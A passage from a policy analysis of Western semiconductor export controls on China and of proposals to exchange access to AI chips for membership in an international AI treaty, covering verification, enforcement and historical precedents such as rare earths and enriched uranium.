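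Buyers' behavior changed more sharply. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the domestic share of China's chip tools at 10 to 15% before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Two other estimates are lower. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026), citing Nikkei, gives 20 to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier, and Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives 21% for the second quarter of 2025. Together, the three sources suggest that domestic tools held a tenth of the market or a little more after sixteen years of official ambition, and that their share then roughly doubled in about three years.

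Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown along with their market share, which can rise merely because foreign machines have become unavailable. Naura's revenue went from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues* reports that AMEC, another large toolmaker, grew more than fivefold over the same period and that Piotech, which makes machines for depositing thin films, grew about thirteenfold. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because China was rapidly building fabs for older kinds of chip. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, also sees the toolmakers' profit margins shrinking as they undercut one another for orders that used to go abroad. This competition leaves them less money for research than their revenue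 suggests.

The case that the controls sped up Chinese fabs' adoption of domestic tools is fairly strong. China had already set a target of 30% domestic tools by 2025 in its Made in China 2025 program, which dates from 2015. It met that target by CSIS's figures and fell short by Caixin's, so one could argue that China did roughly what it had planned and the controls made little difference. But progress was slow before 2019 because Beijing, despite having plenty of plans for domestic tools, lacked fabs willing to use them until the controls gave fabs a reason to.

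### What the studies of companies find

The broadest study is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They collected every Chinese addition to the Entity List and two related American lists, then used a database of supply relationships to identify who had been selling to the listed companies. For each listing, they compared the affected American suppliers with American exporters of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers had not been listed, from three years before the listing to three years after.

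The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% in the 20 days after a listing, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and about $130 billion across all 156. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, and the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. They also ended between 50 and 75% more of their relationships with Chinese companies that the United States had not listed than the comparison group did. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared future listings or the resale of their goods to a listed company. Chinese suppliers therefore gain a larger captive market than the American rules alone would create.

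On the Chinese side, listed companies formed roughly 50 to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies did. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, so domestic suppliers were replacing American ones. This is direct evidence of substitution, though it comes from only 211 annual observations of listed companies across all industries. A count of relationships also doesn't measure the quality of the new parts.

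The idea that lost revenue weakens Western companies' research has less support. Crosignani and colleagues found no fall in the affected suppliers' capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes an analysis of thirty companies that found no harm to their innovation. The controls have so far left part of the Chinese market open. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year, a far larger shock than any of these studies could measure.

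*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2007 American rule to test whether controls make Chinese companies more inventive. The rule restricted goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but after a review officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. This left two groups of Chinese importers, those that had been buying goods the rule went on to restrict and those that had been buying only goods dropped from the draft.

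The first group's imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the second group's. Its worldwide imports of those goods fell by 55.4%, so suppliers elsewhere filled only part of the gap. Its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied the importers with the same kinds of goods increased their related patent applications by 361%, though from a low base, from about 0.02 per company per year to about 0.09.

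Liu and colleagues present these results cautiously, and some are weaker than others. When they matched each importer with a very similar company, the rise in patents held, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Suppliers that did badly and closed before then would be missing, which could make suppliers as a whole look more inventive than they were. The rule also covered a wide range of ordinary industrial products, and a company that can invent a substitute for one of those may be unable to do the same for an EUV mirror.

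Three more studies look at the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compares the patents of companies on the list with those of companies that had similar patent records. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) examines research spending, and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines company accounts.

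| Study | Sample | Change in listed companies relative to similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies, patents from 2006 to 2021 | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturing and information technology companies, 2015 to 2022 | Assets down, no significant change in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies, accounts from 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33%, assets down 36%, no significant change in solvency |

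These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, which may be because the two kinds of control differ. The 2007 rule denied certain products to thousands of mostly private companies, which could carry on with the rest of their business. The Entity List cuts individual companies off from almost everything American, including people. Cao and colleagues found that patents declined only at companies that had worked with American inventors before their listing.

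Hayakawa and Yang also explain why several earlier papers reported that listing makes companies more innovative. Those papers divided research spending by total assets. Assets shrank after listing, so the ratio rose even where spending did not. Huawei is the usual example of a company that responded to pressure with more research, but its research spending grew more slowly after 2018 than before. It rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year, compared with about 19% a year in the three years before 2018.

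The damage to listed companies doesn't seem to fade quickly. Albertson and colleagues find that the loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. But the fifth-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, and the sample leaves out companies that stopped publishing accounts. The companies that remained shrank but did not become insolvent. State support may be part of the reason, because Hayakawa and Yang find that companies under the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies after listing.

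The studies find different effects on the companies that lose foreign inputs and the companies that might replace them. Listed companies shrink and, if they relied on American partners, invent less. Their domestic suppliers gain customers and file more patents, and Cao and colleagues also find a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted fields. The suppliers matter more to Western leverage in the long run, because China becomes independent through its toolmakers and materials companies. But patents and sales measure effort, so these studies can't show how many years, if any, the extra effort takes off the wait for a Chinese machine that works reliably in volume.

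### Why chips and chipmaking tools differ

Export controls include two policies that affect Chinese industry in nearly opposite ways. Refusing to sell finished AI chips hurts Chinese AI developers but helps Chinese chip designers, who compete with Nvidia. Refusing to sell chipmaking tools helps Chinese toolmakers but hurts those chip designers, because the fabs that make their chips use many foreign machines.

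| Western policy | Chinese chip designers and fabs | Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips | Gain customers at once, as far as they can meet the demand | Gain later, if the fabs expand |
| Refuse tools | Make fewer and worse chips for years | Gain customers at once, and better products later |
| Sell chips | Face a stronger competitor | Lose a little, if the fabs grow more slowly |
| Sell tools | Make more and better chips | Lose customers to better foreign machines |

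A government can therefore preserve China's dependence on foreign chips only by risking its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools, and vice versa. Selling chips but withholding tools keeps Chinese chips scarce and poor, so China goes on buying foreign ones. Selling tools keeps China reliant on them, but Chinese fabs will then make more AI chips and China will need fewer foreign ones.

For an AI agreement, the first kind looks more useful. An agreement would ration compute, and a fab with good tools can supply it without anyone's permission. China would also need much longer to bring its own tools up to foreign standards than a well-equipped Chinese fab would need to expand. The drawback of withholding tools therefore comes mostly in the 2030s, when Chinese machines might be ready, while the benefit comes now. That suits someone who expects to need the leverage soon better than someone who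 wants to keep it for decades.

Combining tool controls with chip sales has a weakness, though. It assumes that Chinese companies will buy the chips if Washington lets them.

### The H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with earlier controls, but Washington stopped its sale too in the spring of 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one report that put Nvidia's resulting loss at $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August the Trump administration let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved the H200, a much more capable chip, for a 25% share. It adds that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its presumption against such exports and began reviewing them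 case by case.

Beijing has limited Chinese purchases of Nvidia's chips even when they were the best on offer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. When the H200 became available, Beijing rationed purchases.

Supporters of selling can still argue that Beijing's intervention supports their case. Beijing had purchases to discourage only because Chinese companies wanted the chips, and it had reason to intervene only if it believed, as these supporters do, that imports would take business from domestic chipmakers. They can also argue that the sales were not a fair test, because Washington stopped them, restarted them for a fee and then changed the fee, which gave buyers good reason not to build a business on them. An uninterrupted supply might have kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and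 made it harder for Beijing to move them off it.

The opposing view is that Washington never had the power to preserve China's dependence on foreign chips, because Beijing can control what Chinese companies buy. Beijing can let in enough foreign chips to cover its most urgent shortages and reserve the remaining demand for Huawei. Each imported chip then adds to China's compute without taking an order away from Huawei. By allowing the sales, Washington would give up part of its lead and get very little dependence in return.

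Which reading is more accurate depends on whether Huawei can sell everything it makes. In 2026 it probably could. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output, so Chinese companies that bought H200s were mostly meeting demand that Huawei could not. Foreign chips would begin to displace Chinese ones only once that shortage eased, which is also when Beijing would have the strongest reason to block imports. The argument that selling chips to China slows its shift to domestic ones is therefore weak for now, and later it would hold only if Beijing allowed the imports.

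CSIS cites TrendForce's projection that Chinese designers will hold 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. This projection needs the same caution, because the share depends both on how many chips Chinese companies make and on how many foreign chips the two governments allow in. If Beijing admits fewer H200s, the domestic share rises even if Huawei's output stays the same.

Chip sales can still be useful leverage. Beijing turned down some purchases when Washington was asking for little except money, and it might act differently if the alternative were no chips at all, or if the supply were large and guaranteed. But the two episodes show that an offer of chips has to appeal to the Chinese government, which cares about more than compute, as well as to Chinese companies.

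### Allied suppliers and American content

American controls can also fail without any Chinese progress if companies in allied countries take over the sales that American companies give up. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers in allied countries earned about 14 to 17% more revenue after the United States put their Chinese customers on an export control list. ASML sold lithography machines to companies on an American list for several years before the Dutch government restricted the trade.

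Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured the shift across the chip industry in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a paper from the European Commission's research service. They used monthly exports of 32 types of product from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared products that four rounds of American controls had restricted for China with products and destinations that the controls did not cover.

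American chip exports to China fell by 21%, as Washington intended, but American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other suppliers rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Among them, only Taiwan's exports fell. The increase took about eight months to appear and was largest after the controls of November 2023, which suggests that Chinese fabs were stocking up on foreign machines while they still could.

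*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study by the South Korean institute KIEP, seems to reach a different conclusion. It reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 32.5% after October 2022. But they fell most in regions with advanced production and foreign-owned plants, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and the study also finds that Dutch exports to China increased. The delay that Bonnet and colleagues found may explain part of the difference.

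The country a machine ships from is also an unreliable guide to which country's company made it. Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of equipment coming directly from the United States in 2025, down more than 34% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. But KrASIA reports that Chinese buyers have been obtaining American tools through Southeast Asia, so some of the apparent gains by Singapore and Malaysia may be sales by American companies.

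Partial controls of this kind may be the worst sort for keeping leverage. They show China that it could lose its foreign suppliers, which justifies spending on substitutes, and they leave it time to fill its fabs with foreign machines while those substitutes mature. Complete controls would give China an even stronger incentive to replace foreign tools, but its fabs would produce far less in the meantime.

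Allied governments did move towards the American position. Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls on certain chipmaking equipment in 2023, by agreement with Washington, and the Dutch extended theirs in April 2025. Their companies relied heavily on China, which bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign suppliers in 2024, according to Caixin Global. China accounted for 44% of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron and 36% at both the Dutch company ASML and the American company Applied Materials. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep giving up such sales to enforce a policy that Washington undercuts with its own chip deals. That is a fair question, but the Dutch now have less at stake because China's share of ASML's sales has more than halved since 2024.

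In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Compelling allies to follow, as the MATCH Act would, might close the gaps that Bonnet and colleagues measured. But it would also give allied companies a stronger reason to remove American parts and technology from their machines to escape American jurisdiction.

Specialists call the removal of such content "design-out", while "design-around" means developing a different technology that the controls don't cover. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 CSIS report warning that Chinese companies are doing both, which makes the controls less effective in the long run. There is less evidence that allied companies are doing the same. For a maker of advanced tools it would be slow and expensive, because a redesigned component has to be proven again in customers' fabs. But a bill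 that threatens a company's largest foreign market could make the expense worthwhile.

A sale that moves from an American company to a Dutch or Japanese one does not necessarily weaken an AI agreement. In Long's model of a complete break, American companies would lose $77 billion, of which companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion and companies in mainland China only $9 billion. Most of the leverage would therefore pass to allies. China would be as dependent as before if those allies belonged to the agreement and enforced its terms, but if they stayed outside it, Washington would have given them the trade and lost its say over how they use it.

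### What happened after China restricted rare earths in 2010

China has held a similar position as a seller of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and many other products. In 2010 it mined nearly all of the world's supply. That year it cut its export quotas, and shipments to Japan were disrupted during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea. This gave Japan and other buyers the same reason to diversify their suppliers that the October 2022 controls later gave Chinese fabs.

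They responded quickly. In 2011, Japan's state resources agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into the Australian miner Lynas, and the American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Liu et al. and Albertson et al. both cite research by Alfaro et al. (2025), which found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and a worldwide rise in innovation in the industries that use rare earths most. Critics of chip controls predict that those controls will have the same effect.

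Dependence fell much more slowly. Japan bought roughly 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and still bought about 60% more than a decade later. Prices collapsed once the panic passed and Chinese supply returned, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China restricted rare earths again in 2025, with considerable effect. A supplier can evidently use this kind of leverage, provoke a determined response and still have most of its leverage fifteen years later.

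The rare-earth case is encouraging for those who want to use chip controls, and in one respect it understates their leverage. Other countries had rare-earth deposits and knew how to mine them, whereas nobody outside ASML's supplier network knows how to make a commercial EUV machine. But Japan's dependence lasted largely because cheap Chinese supply returned and private companies went back to buying it. Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would not let Chinese companies do the same with foreign chips. A state willing to keep paying for inferior domestic products after foreign ones return can protect its new suppliers from the competition that ruined Molycorp.

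## How access to chips could be exchanged for treaty membership

In an exchange of chips for treaty membership, the suppliers' governments would ask the buyer's government to limit AI development on its territory and to let outsiders check that it does. When the US government reopened sales of the H20 and H200 to China, by contrast, it asked mainly for a share of the revenue. Four published proposals describe an exchange for treaty membership. They follow much the same sequence but differ on who checks compliance and which states must agree before the process can start.

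### From the first terms to a cut-off

If a state with no chip industry wants its companies to import advanced AI chips, the suppliers' governments must first decide what to demand of it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests a licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train any model that takes more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ operations). Data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence, and they could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

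Once the state has passed these rules into law, someone has to certify that they meet the agreed standard. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization to do this, modeled on the bodies that audit national regulators in aviation, shipping and finance. It would certify the state as a whole and let the state's own regulator inspect companies. Developers' trade secrets would stay in the country, but the certifier would see less of what the companies do.

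Companies in a certified state could then buy chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every change of owner in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

After installation, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Scher and colleagues add cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to confirm that the operator described them truthfully.

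Under their draft, a state accused of a breach by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council can then order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Under O'Keefe's (2024) plan in *Chips for Peace*, a state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and cut off from advanced AI hardware and software. Belfield would let a state buy chips again once it complied.

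### Four designs

| Design | Who certifies | What members receive | What non-members lose | Who must agree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | A new International AI Organization | Trade in AI products and, optionally, chips; help with regulation | Sales of AI products to members and, optionally, chips | A small group of states with large markets or advanced AI |
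| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | International experts and other members | Chips, cloud computing and a share of AI's benefits | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | The United States and its democratic allies |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | A new International AI Agency | The right to import the most advanced chips in quantity | That right | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
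| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | A technical body, plus separate American and Chinese checks | Chips by default, chipmaking equipment case by case | Both, and freedom to buy other advanced chips | The United States and China |

The main penalty in Trager and colleagues' design is that members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states. A ban on chip exports would supplement this. The import ban's force depends on the size of the members' markets, so it would still hurt a non-member that had found another chip supplier. It would do little to stop a developer who sells nothing abroad, though, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

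Hoffman and colleagues (2022) found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging for all four designs, but states may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties whose aims they already share. In that case, the penalties would explain only part of the treaties' success.

Chips are also a weaker reward for joining when an agreement limits AI development more strictly. O'Keefe and Belfield would let members train the most advanced models if they met safety standards. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Their members could run existing models and train small ones, but could not use the chips to train larger models, which is what many buyers most want them for. Scher and colleagues therefore rely less on chips as a reward. They expect most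 states to join once they understand the danger, and would use sanctions against some of the rest.

Speed matters if the suppliers' lead is shrinking. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process and governments to agree on the structure within six months. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, and would withhold chips from non-members only in the last of four phases, after the registry, audits and security features in the chips. By then the suppliers might have lost most of their leverage. Belfield argues that stronger export controls in the meantime would preserve it, which assumes that the controls don't cause suppliers to lose it sooner.

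Every design also needs Taiwan's participation, but China disputes Taiwan's status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Article VI: who may buy chips and equipment

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed members-only trade clause. Article VI sets different rules for three groups of products.

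| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval by default, with tracking | Refusal by default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council consents | Refusal by default |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | No restriction | Only with authorization and tracking |

"Advanced" here means the 28-nanometer generation or newer. The third group therefore includes phone processors and many other everyday products, and the agreement could affect far more of a non-member's economy than AI.

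Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds a chip industry with imported machines and then leaves. A fab making a million AI chips a year would need only about five weeks to replace a cancelled shipment of 100,000.

Under the rule on equipment, the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve sales within a member state as well as between members. The United States could therefore stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese fab, and China could stop ASML from supplying TSMC. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. If China complied, its effort to replace foreign suppliers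 would slow down or stop, and the treaty would protect a Western lead that would otherwise be temporary. China would therefore have good reason to demand foreign machines in exchange for joining.

Non-members could still rent chips located in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although Scher and colleagues note that members could also end this access. A state that only wants to use AI would lose little by renting, so it would have less reason to join. The monitoring would prevent states from training forbidden models on rented chips.

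### What the supplier keeps after delivery

A threat to stop supply works only on a state that still needs more chips. Suppose a supplier promises a new member 100,000 chips that each work for five years. The supplier could deliver them all at the start of the first year, or 20,000 at the start of each of the first five years. One measure of the supplier's leverage is how much computing the state could still do if supply stopped, which the table gives in chip-years (one chip working for one year). A lower number means more leverage.

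| Supply stops just after the start of | Chip-years left, all delivered at once | Chip-years left, yearly batches | Chips still owed, yearly batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Year 2 | 400,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Year 3 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 40,000 |
| Year 4 | 200,000 | 280,000 | 20,000 |
| Year 5 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0 |

Delivering chips in batches rather than all at once gives the supplier much more leverage in the first two years and slightly more in the third. It gives the supplier less from the fourth year on, because chips that arrive together also wear out together. A state that received all its chips at once must replace them all at the start of year 6, and would have no working chips if the supplier refused. A state supplied in batches needs 20,000 replacements a year, so a refusal would reduce its computing power by a fifth each year.

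Staged delivery is most useful at the beginning, when the supplier knows least about whether the new member will keep its word. But the member gets 40% less computing over the first five years, 300,000 chip-years instead of 500,000, and would probably want something in return.

Control over servicing gives the supplier a little more leverage. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the supplier refused repairs and spares, a single delivery of 100,000 chips would shrink to about 81,000 working ones by the start of year 5. Few governments would change their AI policy to avoid a loss of that size.

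Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon outclass them, so companies have to keep buying to stay competitive. This is true of commercial competition, but old chips still matter for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI, because they can do more as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a chip kept for two years could do training work that would have taken nine such chips when it was new.

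Cutting off chip supplies is also slow compared with a breach. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would pass it in about three hours and finish a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. The accused state has five days just to explain itself. The prospect of losing future chips may deter a breach, but stopping one already under way requires the ability to switch the chips off.

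### Rented chips and renewable licences

If a state rents computing power, the supplier keeps the chips and can end access at once, with technology that cloud companies already use. This works best when the data center is in the supplier's own country or a reliable third country, since a government could seize a data center on its own territory.

Renting out chips also carries a risk, because a customer may be able to train a model, copy it and leave. O'Keefe warns more generally against benefits that let a state abandon the agreement and keep what it received, whether chips or models. To stop customers from taking trained models, the data center would need strong enough security, and the supplier would have to know what its customers were training.

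A renewable licence would extend similar control to chips in other countries. Each chip would have a built-in lock and need fresh digital approval at set intervals to keep working. If a state broke the agreement, the licensing body would withhold approval and that state's chips would stop working. Scher and colleagues mention this as an option, along with switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centers.

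Such locks were not ready in late 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that developing controls able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the full two to five years were still needed. They hoped that adding the controls to existing chips would then take one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Waiting for new chips with built-in controls might take four years. By these estimates, modified chips would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest and new ones in late 2031, or in 2032 and 2034 if development is slow.

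In a separate review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one approach, which would attach a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and physical inspections would often have to be used instead until then.

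Governments would also have to decide who controls the approvals. If a single supplier country did, it could shut down every other member's data centers. If several governments all had to approve each renewal, any one of them could disable the chips by refusing. Requiring only a majority would prevent any supplier from acting alone, but a state with enough allies could break the rules and keep its chips running. Some buyers might prefer a slower Chinese chip that needs no approval to keep running.

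### Members that comply only on paper

A state that joins the treaty only to get chips has a reason to do no more than is needed to keep receiving them. It could pass the required laws but leave its regulator without staff, or let a favored company ignore them.

Trager and colleagues respond that the certifier should judge results as well as laws. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, which assesses whether national authorities achieve 11 specified outcomes. They report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the increase may show only that governments got better at meeting the standards. An AI agreement would have the same problem, since a certifier can count inspections more easily than it can detect a secret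 training run.

The new organization would monitor companies on request for states that lack skilled regulators. This would help governments that cannot enforce the rules but do little about those that don't want to. O'Keefe would also rely on inspections by international experts, reviews by other members, and the intelligence services of powerful states.

A state could also comply fully with some of these designs and still do what they are meant to prevent. The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI and leaves military and intelligence systems to separate agreements. A certified state could therefore use imported chips in a military program without breaking its obligations, unless the export licence forbade it. O'Keefe admits that governments may be unwilling to regulate their own AI projects strictly.

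The draft by Scher and colleagues covers government projects too, and relies much less on national regulators. Inspectors would have continuous access to every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members could also request inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in any country, and would offer asylum to people who reported violations. These measures would make it hard for a small state to pretend to comply. They are weaker against the United States and China, the two most powerful members, because both must consent to any inspection of a suspected site. Each could block an inspection of itself, so the other would have to rely on its own intelligence.

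### Suppliers that undercut one another

A supplier can profit by selling to a buyer that another supplier has refused, as allied companies found when American companies stopped supplying listed Chinese customers.

In existing export control groups, such as those for missile parts and chemical weapons ingredients, members share information about their decisions and follow a "no undercut" policy, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to find another seller. Trager and colleagues suggest also making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that sold chips to a non-member would lose its certification and therefore its trade in AI products and components with the other members.

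Most chip suppliers depend on technology from other members, so the threat would be effective against them. The restrictions would also apply by default, so governments would need political effort to lift them rather than to impose them.

The threat would be much harder to use against the United States, because other members could not exclude it without losing Nvidia's chips and most of their design software. Trager and colleagues accept that if one key state left, others could follow, weakening or ending the arrangement. The largest supplier can also relax a restriction itself, as happened with the H200 sales. O'Keefe proposes procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone but doesn't describe them.

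Belfield gives a different reason for supplier countries to keep cooperating. Governments that regulate their own AI developers won't want to equip those developers' competitors in a haven state. This argument is strongest for the United States, which has the leading developers, and weaker for the Netherlands, whose chip industry mainly sells chipmaking machines and would lose orders to protect other countries' AI companies.

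### The charge of a cartel

A few rich states that control a scarce product and set political terms for its sale will look like a cartel to many buyers. Belfield expects the agreement to draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent the terms. He argues in response that today's export controls refuse some states outright, while an agreement would give them a way to qualify. That is a fair answer to states that can't buy chips now, but states that already can would face a new condition on their purchases.

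O'Keefe responds by proposing to offer more than chips. States that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members, who would help decide what they received. The options include cheap access to advanced models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. The first two are the easiest to withdraw after a breach if the models and chips stay abroad, but they leave the recipient dependent on the states it accuses of running a cartel.

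The proposals also differ on voting rights. Trager and colleagues would give states without advanced AI industries seats on the governing board. They accept that a smaller club could start sooner but would have less legitimacy. Scher and colleagues would leave decisions to the United States and China at first, though the two could admit others to the Executive Council. They argue that this reflects where power over AI lies and lets the agreement adapt quickly. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop states from stockpiling them. The limit would be meant for safety, but it would probably raise chip prices, as cartels do when they limit output.

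*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, warns that excluded states might learn to make their own chips and form rival coalitions. It recommends inviting states that could become technologically independent, even if they don't share the founders' outlook. China is the obvious candidate, and O'Keefe agrees that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. But states close to technological independence will also need foreign chips for the shortest time, so they can demand more than chips for joining, such as a say in the rules.

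## What happened when nuclear fuel and ozone-depleting chemicals were used this way

Governments have tied trade to treaty obligations before. From the 1950s, the United States supplied enriched uranium only to countries that accepted limits on how they used it. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, barred members from trading restricted chemicals with non-members. The American hold on uranium weakened within about twenty-five years, though many of the limits outlasted it. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The two cases offer some evidence on whether access to a good can bring states into an agreement and whether they stay once they can get the good elsewhere.

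### The American near-monopoly on enriched uranium

Most reactors need fuel with about 3% U-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, but natural uranium contains only about 0.7%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the same technology can produce material for a bomb. The United States built its plants for weapons in the 1940s and had spare capacity a decade later, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979). It still monopolized enrichment for reactors outside the Soviet bloc in the early 1970s, according to *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

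President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology in December 1953, and the United States signed 22 cooperation agreements in 1955 alone. The agreements generally provided for inspections. Buyers also needed American permission to pass the fuel to another country or to reprocess it, which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. American inspectors did the inspections at first, but in 1963 the United States began handing them over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After that, the inspections no longer depended on the United States being the seller.

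The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned these separate deals into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, all members agree to cooperate on nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament talks. The parties have never settled how much technology the bargain covers. The United States held that it excluded enrichment and reprocessing, while many developing countries read it as giving them a right to both.

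Reactors use up their fuel, which gives a supplier leverage that a chip seller lacks. Operators replace between a fifth and a third of the fuel about once a year. But utilities had large stocks, and fuel spends many months in processing. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most major nuclear countries could keep their reactors running for three to six years after losing their uranium supply, and often for several years after losing enrichment. Even a near-monopolist could not have forced a quick policy change by stopping deliveries.

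### How the United States lost its position

European governments started building alternatives before Washington tightened its terms. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1970, and that same year European utilities began signing contracts for Soviet enrichment. A French-led group, Eurodif, followed in 1972. Neff and Jacoby think commercial rivalry was one reason, since European companies wanted to export reactors but depended on their American competitors' government for the fuel.

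In 1973 the United States began to require nuclear fuel customers to commit to their first fuel load eight years in advance, and the rush of orders exceeded what its plants could supply. When it stopped taking orders in 1974, it had unfilled requests for 91,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, 75,000 of them from abroad. It later found room for about half. It stopped because it had run out of capacity and wanted private companies to build the next plants, not for any reason related to weapons. The suspension lasted almost four years, and foreign suppliers used the time to establish themselves, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981).

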